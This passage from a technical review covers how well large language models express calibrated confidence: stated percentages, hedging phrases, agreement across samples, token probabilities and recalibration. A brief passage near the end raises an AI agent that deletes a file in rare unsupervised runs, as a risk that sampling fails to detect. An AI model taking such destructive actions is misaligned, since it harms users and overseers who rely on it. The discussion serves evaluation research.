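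In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from three reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high confidence values as right ones.

Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this because it can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. For a confidence value that the model writes with probability $\pi_i$, the push on its logit is

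$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for that value and $J$ the average over all values. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model writes "95%" 98 times in 100 and "50%" twice. The honest value earns more, but its push is only 0.004. If the model wrote both equally often, it would be 0.051, about 13 times as strong.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and label each response with a confidence value, which is the average of the share of the 50 that were correct and the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if not). They then balance the data so that low, middle and high values appear equally often. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

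These are the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight of general questions.

| Training | Mathematics: calibration error | AUROC | General: calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| The same, after the extra stage | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

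The extra stage also helped the four other reinforcement-learning methods they tried. Stated confidence became a good signal of correctness in mathematics, the subject of the training, but remained a weak one on general questions. The Brier score on those questions was 0.232 after both stages, slightly better than the 0.248 the model would have scored by always stating its average accuracy of 45.7% as its confidence.

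### "Fairly sure" as a signal

People usually express doubt in words, which are less precise than they seem. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean any probability from 17% to 89%. A model's phrases could still be useful if it used them consistently, because someone could then check how often its "fairly certain" answers are right.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested seven models on seven question sets. They measured the accuracy of answers containing each confidence phrase on training questions, then used that accuracy as the confidence for new answers with the same phrase. The average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points when the new questions came from the same set and 17.7 when they came from another. When the models stated their confidence as numbers, the error was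 16.6. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also varied between sets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21.

A hedge might track a model's uncertainty even where it doesn't track accuracy. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) compared the hedging in a model's sentences with how rarely the model's other samples contradicted those sentences. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. Each phrase corresponded to different levels of confidence in different sets, and the averages for different phrases were close together. Much of the apparent stability in the phrases' order came from sentences without any hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. For such a model, whether it hedges is more informative than which hedge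 it uses.

Training a model to express confidence in numbers can also improve how it expresses confidence in words. After Li and colleagues trained Llama on percentages, they asked it to express its uncertainty freely, and it used phrases such as "I'm fairly certain". GPT-4o converted these phrases into percentages, which had an average AUROC of 0.682, about the same as the 0.674 for the numbers Llama stated itself. Words did worse than percentages when the model had to choose from a short fixed list. With Wang and colleagues' two-stage training, "low", "medium" and "high" reached an AUROC of 0.796 in mathematics, compared with 0.863 for percentages.

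## Whether the argument supports black-box calibration

Black-box methods use only the text that a model returns. Stated confidence is one example, and agreement, the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, is another. Xiong and colleagues argue for such methods from three premises:

1. Token probabilities capture a model's uncertainty about its next token, not about what the text means.
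2. Commercial services return only text and hide the probabilities.
3. Training a model to express its confidence takes more computing power than many researchers have.

They conclude that researchers need ways to draw a model's confidence from its text alone.

### What each premise supports

The premise about wording is a reason to measure confidence in meanings instead of strings. It doesn't favour text-only methods, because several white-box methods measure confidence in meanings too.

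| Score | Aims at meaning | Needs only text |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | No | No |
| Summed probability of sampled answers | Yes | No |
| P(True) | Yes | No |
| Probe on hidden states | Yes | No |
| Agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Yes | Yes |

The premise can also weaken the case for using agreement between replies. Counting how many replies give each answer only estimates that answer's summed probability, so agreement, like semantic entropy, is informative only if token probabilities are. Xiong and colleagues accept this connection, as they think agreement works because repeated sampling approximates the distribution the model learned. They expect it to fail where that distribution is poorly calibrated.

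The premise about cost rules out retraining a large model, but not using token probabilities, which need no training and come with the answer. Small add-ons also take little compute to train. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM*, trained a separate confidence predictor on a single consumer graphics card.

The remaining premise, about access, is the only one that requires black-box methods. If a service hides its probabilities, users have to work from text, whatever the probabilities mean. But companies set this policy and can change it.

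Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give a different reason to care about the text. The people and programs that act on a model's answer see only what it wrote, so they rely on the confidence the text conveys. This is a good reason to *evaluate* stated confidence, but it doesn't mean the confidence score has to come from text alone. A company could compute one from hidden states and train its model to write it, as Xi and colleagues did.

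### What services return in late 2026

Anthropic offers an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's models call Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, whose example model is Claude Opus 5.5, the interface ignores requests for logprobs, returns one reply per request and caps the temperature at 1. A program can still measure agreement among sampled answers, but each sample needs a separate request.

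With OpenAI's models, access to token probabilities seems to depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. In tests that developers reported in 2026 in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned these probabilities, though requesting several alternative tokens often caused a server error. The requests they posted in full had reasoning switched off, and one developer quoted an error message that reasoning models do not support logprobs.

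Developers can switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the earlier rule still applies, Astra returns no token probabilities. EvoLink, a reseller, lists requests for them as rejected, though a reseller's page is weak evidence.

Developers reported a similar refusal from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Get logprobs at output token level*, but that model is too old to show what Google offers now.

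Some commercial services do provide token probabilities, and anyone who runs an open-weight model has full access to them. Sheng and colleagues obtained them from two proprietary Chinese models, Qwen-flash and Doubao-flash, and write that most mainstream black-box models offer them. They call their method black-box because it does not need the model's parameters, but it counts as white-box under the two-way division used here because it uses token probabilities.

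The premise about access therefore holds for some of the strongest commercial models, but not for all commercial models. When a model reasons at length, hiding the probabilities of its final answer may also matter less than it seems, because they mostly reflect how predictable the answer is given the reasoning already written.

### Prompt, sample, aggregate

Xiong and colleagues divide black-box methods into three steps. The first is to prompt the model for an answer and a confidence level, and they tried five ways of doing this. The first three were a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and Tian and colleagues' request for several guesses with a probability for each. In the fourth, they requested a confidence level for every step of the reasoning and multiplied the levels, so that five steps at 95% give 77%. Like a sequence probability, this product falls with every extra step.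 In the fifth, they put the finished answer into a new conversation and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

The second step is to collect several replies. The simplest way is to repeat the prompt, which they did five times at a temperature of 0.7. They also tried rewording the question and adding a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer might be" followed by a wrong answer. They took the idea of hints from human behaviour, since people who are sure of an answer tend to stick to it.

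The third step combines the replies into one score. For an answer $\tilde Y$ and $M$ sampled answers $\hat Y_i$, agreement is

$$C_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat Y_i = \tilde Y\}$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If each reply also states a confidence $C_i$, the confidence-weighted version is

$$C_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{\hat Y_i = \tilde Y\}\,C_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

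Suppose three replies name Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*, with confidences of 95%, 95% and 90%, and two name Wallace, each with 60%. The agreement on Darwin is 3/5, or 0.6. The weighted score is higher, at 280/400, or 0.7, because the replies that name Wallace have lower confidences.

Weighting also gives finer distinctions, since unweighted agreement among five replies can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. But the stated confidences cancel out when all the replies agree. If the answer in all five is Darwin, the weighted score is 1, even if every stated confidence is only 50%.

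Another way to combine replies uses only the order of the guesses. If a model lists several guesses each time, the program looks for probabilities that best explain which guess comes before which. It assumes that answer $u$ comes before answer $v$ with probability

$$\frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)}$$

If Darwin and Wallace are the only guesses and Darwin ranks first in four of five lists, the best fit gives Darwin a probability of 0.8. This method doesn't use the stated percentages, which helps if a model ranks its guesses more accurately than it assigns them percentages.

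### Results from the first generation of chatbots

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest. When simply asked for their confidence, the models mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Averaged over eight test sets, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.513 for GPT-3 to 0.627 for GPT-4, and the calibration error was 0.520 for GPT-3 and 0.180 for GPT-4.

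Better prompts reduced the calibration error, but often only by making the answers more accurate. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step on the GSM8K word problems, its stated confidence stayed high while its accuracy rose from 28% to 80.3%. Its calibration error therefore fell from 0.66 to 0.10, even though its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55.

GPT-4 is the extreme case. It answered 93.6% of the GSM8K problems correctly when it reasoned step by step, and gave its confidence as 100% every time. Its calibration error was therefore only 0.064, but its confidence scores could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

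Agreement ranked answers much better. These are GPT-3.5's AUROCs when it reasoned step by step:

| Test set | Stated confidence, one reply | Agreement, five replies |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.548 | 0.927 |
| Business ethics | 0.560 | 0.790 |
| Date understanding | 0.574 | 0.668 |
| Professional law | 0.522 | 0.656 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.598 | 0.608 |

On average, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.73, and the calibration error fell from 0.250 to 0.187. The difference between GSM8K and StrategyQA probably depends on how many wrong answers are possible. Mistakes in a calculation can lead to many different numbers, so wrong replies tend to disagree, whereas wrong replies to a yes-or-no question all give the same answer.

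Weighting by stated confidence made less difference. For GPT-3.5, it raised the average AUROC from 0.730 to 0.745 and cut the calibration error from 0.187 to 0.148. For GPT-4, with the prompt that asks for several guesses, agreement and weighted agreement both averaged an AUROC of 0.669 across six test sets. The weighted score was better on five of the sets but fell below chance on GSM8K, to 0.41.

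The method based on the order of guesses had a slightly higher AUROC on the same six sets (0.676) and a much lower calibration error (0.069, compared with 0.120 for agreement). Xiong and colleagues also report an error of 0.028 for this method, but only on questions about sports. No method worked well on professional law, where the best AUROC was 0.680.

#### Compared with token probabilities

Xiong and colleagues report that white-box methods did better than black-box ones, but by a narrow margin, with an AUROC of 0.605 compared with 0.522. In an appendix, they compare GPT-3's stated confidence with three scores built from its token probabilities, using two prompts and five test sets. Averaging their results over the five sets gives these AUROCs:

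| Score | Several guesses | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.542 | 0.503 |
| Sequence probability | 0.603 | 0.554 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.605 | 0.556 |
| Probability of the final answer's tokens | 0.625 | 0.554 |

The two headline figures don't seem to be directly comparable. The 0.522 matches the average for stated confidence over both prompts, while the 0.605 matches length-normalised probability with the several-guesses prompt alone. Token probabilities still score about 0.05 to 0.08 higher than stated confidence with either prompt.

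That gap looks less narrow when measured from chance, which is 0.5. In the headline comparison, stated confidence was only 0.022 above chance, and the token score was 0.105 above it. Both are poor, partly because GPT-3 was a weak model that solved 11.5% of the GSM8K problems with the several-guesses prompt. Later models show a wider gap in some settings, as GPT-4o did on Bentegeac and colleagues' medical exam questions.

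The black-box score in this appendix is the model's stated confidence, not agreement among sampled answers, so the comparison doesn't show that token probabilities beat black-box methods in general. In Aichberger and colleagues' tests, sampling methods nearly matched sequence probability.

Sheng and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated confidence on two Chinese exams, one in medicine and one in finance. They sorted three models' answers into three categories (known, half known and unknown) and used F1 to measure how well each method recovered them. F1 combines the share of a category's members that a method finds with the share of its guesses that are right. Token probabilities scored higher in all six comparisons, for example 0.648 against 0.395 for Doubao-flash on the medical exam. However, the researchers had defined the categories partly by token probability, which gives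 that method an unfair advantage.

### Recalibration on marked answers

Platt scaling is a common way to recalibrate a score whose values are too high or too low. It fits two numbers, $w$ and $b$, to answers marked right or wrong and replaces each score $c$ with

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(w \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right)$$

where $\sigma$, as in P(IK), squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. The score $c$ can be a token probability, a stated confidence or a level of agreement. As long as $w$ is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

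Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% on 100 marked questions, of which it gets 70 right, and 70% on another 100, of which it gets 50 right. The fit gives $w = 0.63$ and $b = -0.53$, which turns 90% into 70% and 70% into 50%. A stated confidence of 80% on a new answer becomes 58%. The calibration error on the marked questions falls from 0.2 to zero.

The same correction has different effects on other questions:

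| Stated | After correction | Accuracy on harder questions | Accuracy on easier questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| 70% | 50% | 30% | 70% |

On the harder questions, the correction halves the error, from 0.4 to 0.2. On the easier questions, the stated numbers had no error, so the correction adds one of 0.2. Recalibration transfers when the model's confidence is wrong in the same direction on both sets, but it can make calibration worse when the direction changes. Ma and colleagues saw this happen when they fitted a curve on hard mathematics problems and applied it to easier ones.

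In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested such transfers with five open models and three sets of questions. They recalibrated a confidence score on 30% of one set, looked up hedging phrases of matching strength, and had a language model rewrite each answer with those phrases. Three other language models judged how confident the answers sounded before and after rewriting, and the researchers compared these judgments with the answers' accuracy.

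When the score was agreement among 20 replies, the method cut calibration error by 45% to 59% on new questions from the same set and by 30% to 62% on a different set. Yeh and colleagues explain that a correction transfers when the errors in both sets go in the same direction, as in the worked example.

The paper calls agreement the most robust of the three scores it tested, but the advantage is small. When the set of questions changed, agreement reduced calibration error by an average of 44%, and length-normalised probability by 45%. Using only text was therefore almost as effective here, but it didn't improve transfer. The comparison is also not purely between one reply and many, because the paper computed length-normalised probability from the replies in the largest group of matching answers.

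### Does confidence stay the same when the wording changes?

If the problem with token probabilities is that they depend on wording, a better score should stay the same when an answer's wording changes and change when its meaning does. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested for this on nine models, including GPT-4o, using short factual questions from four datasets.

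Each model answered every question ten times, and GPT-4o grouped the answers by meaning. Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence given to answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity measures how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence when the prompt changes but the answer doesn't.

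| Score | AUROC | Calibration error | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.729 | 0.280 | 0.916 | 0.973 | 0.194 |
| Probability after Platt scaling | 0.766 | 0.162 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.045 |
| Stated confidence | 0.629 | 0.384 | 0.904 | 0.993 | 0.065 |
| P(True) | 0.774 | 0.256 | 0.939 | 0.985 | 0.229 |
| Trained text classifier | 0.754 | 0.117 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.072 |
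| Random numbers | 0.489 | 0.262 | 0.728 | 0.754 | 0.091 |

As the thesis predicts, length-normalised probability varied more with the wording of the answer than any other measure except random numbers. In one example, the right answer was "ovary", and three ways of writing it received length-normalised probabilities of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.44, while the wrong answer "Fallopian" received 0.75. P(True) was 1.00 for all three forms of "ovary" and 0.00 for "Fallopian".

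Stated confidence was stable across wordings, but partly because it hardly changed at all. In the same example, GPT-4o stated 90% for every form of "ovary" and 95% for "Fallopian". On average, stated confidence was less sensitive to a change of meaning than random numbers were. The larger models were generally more sensitive than the small ones, with scores of 0.150 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.105 for GPT-4o and 0.013 for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

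Neither stability nor sensitivity means much by itself. A constant score is perfectly stable, and random numbers look sensitive just because they vary. Platt scaling also lowers sensitivity just by narrowing the range of scores. Dividing sensitivity by the spread within a meaning, which is 1 minus the stability, roughly corrects for these problems. The result is about 15 for P(True), 9 for both stated confidence and the text classifier, 7 for length-normalised probability with or without scaling, and 0.4 for random numbers. P(True), a white-box score, comes closest to meeting the thesis's requirements by this measure too.

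The robustness figures are unfair to stated confidence. For most of the scores, Xia and colleagues varied only the instruction to answer, for example by asking for "minimal words". For stated confidence, they varied the request for confidence itself, sometimes replacing numbers with phrases such as "highly likely". The stated confidence for one of GPT-4o's answers ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, depending on how they asked. When they varied only the instruction to answer, the robustness of stated confidence rose from 0.904 to 0.968, higher than that of P(True).

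The text classifier is the best argument for black-box methods in this study because it had the lowest calibration error of all the scores. It is a small language model that reads only the question and the answer, and it was trained on answers marked right or wrong. Its low sensitivity suggests that it relies largely on the question, as P(IK) does. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score that ignored the answer and reflected only the difficulty of each question still had an AUROC of 0.83 and nearly perfect calibration.

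Xia and colleagues left out agreement because their measures already need many samples. Agreement passes the stability test by construction, because every wording in a group gets the group's share of the replies. No one has yet measured how much agreement changes when the question is reworded.

### The cost and limits of repeated sampling

Generating five replies takes about five times as much computation as generating one. Xiong and colleagues tried up to 13 and found that each additional reply helped less. Yeh and colleagues list the computation needed for their 20 replies as a limitation of their best score. Reasoning models need the most computation because they repeat their reasoning for every sample. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, ten samples take 20,000. Where a service provides token probabilities, they come with the first reply, and P(True) needs only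 one more short request.

More samples also improve precision slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many. This slow improvement matters most when a model is nearly certain. On Bentegeac and colleagues' exam, tiny differences between GPT-4's letter probabilities near 100% helped rank its answers, but sampling can barely detect such differences. Ten replies will all agree 90% of the time if the answer's probability is 0.99, and 99.9% of the time if it is 0.9999. An even chance of seeing at least one different reply requires 69 samples in the first case and about 6,900 in the second.

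Rare outputs can matter in themselves when a model acts without supervision. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that advanced models can take actions at very low probabilities, which standard measures of calibration miss. If a model deletes a file in one run out of a thousand, ten sampled runs have a 99% chance of including no deletion, but thousands of runs will probably include at least one.

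Agreement between replies can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time, even when the replies are weighted by stated confidence. Neither can semantic entropy or sequence probability. Misleading hints might expose some of these errors by leading the model to abandon an answer it would otherwise repeat. In the 2023 experiments, however, agreement under misleading hints had an average AUROC of 0.696 for GPT-3.5, lower than the 0.730 from asking the same question again.
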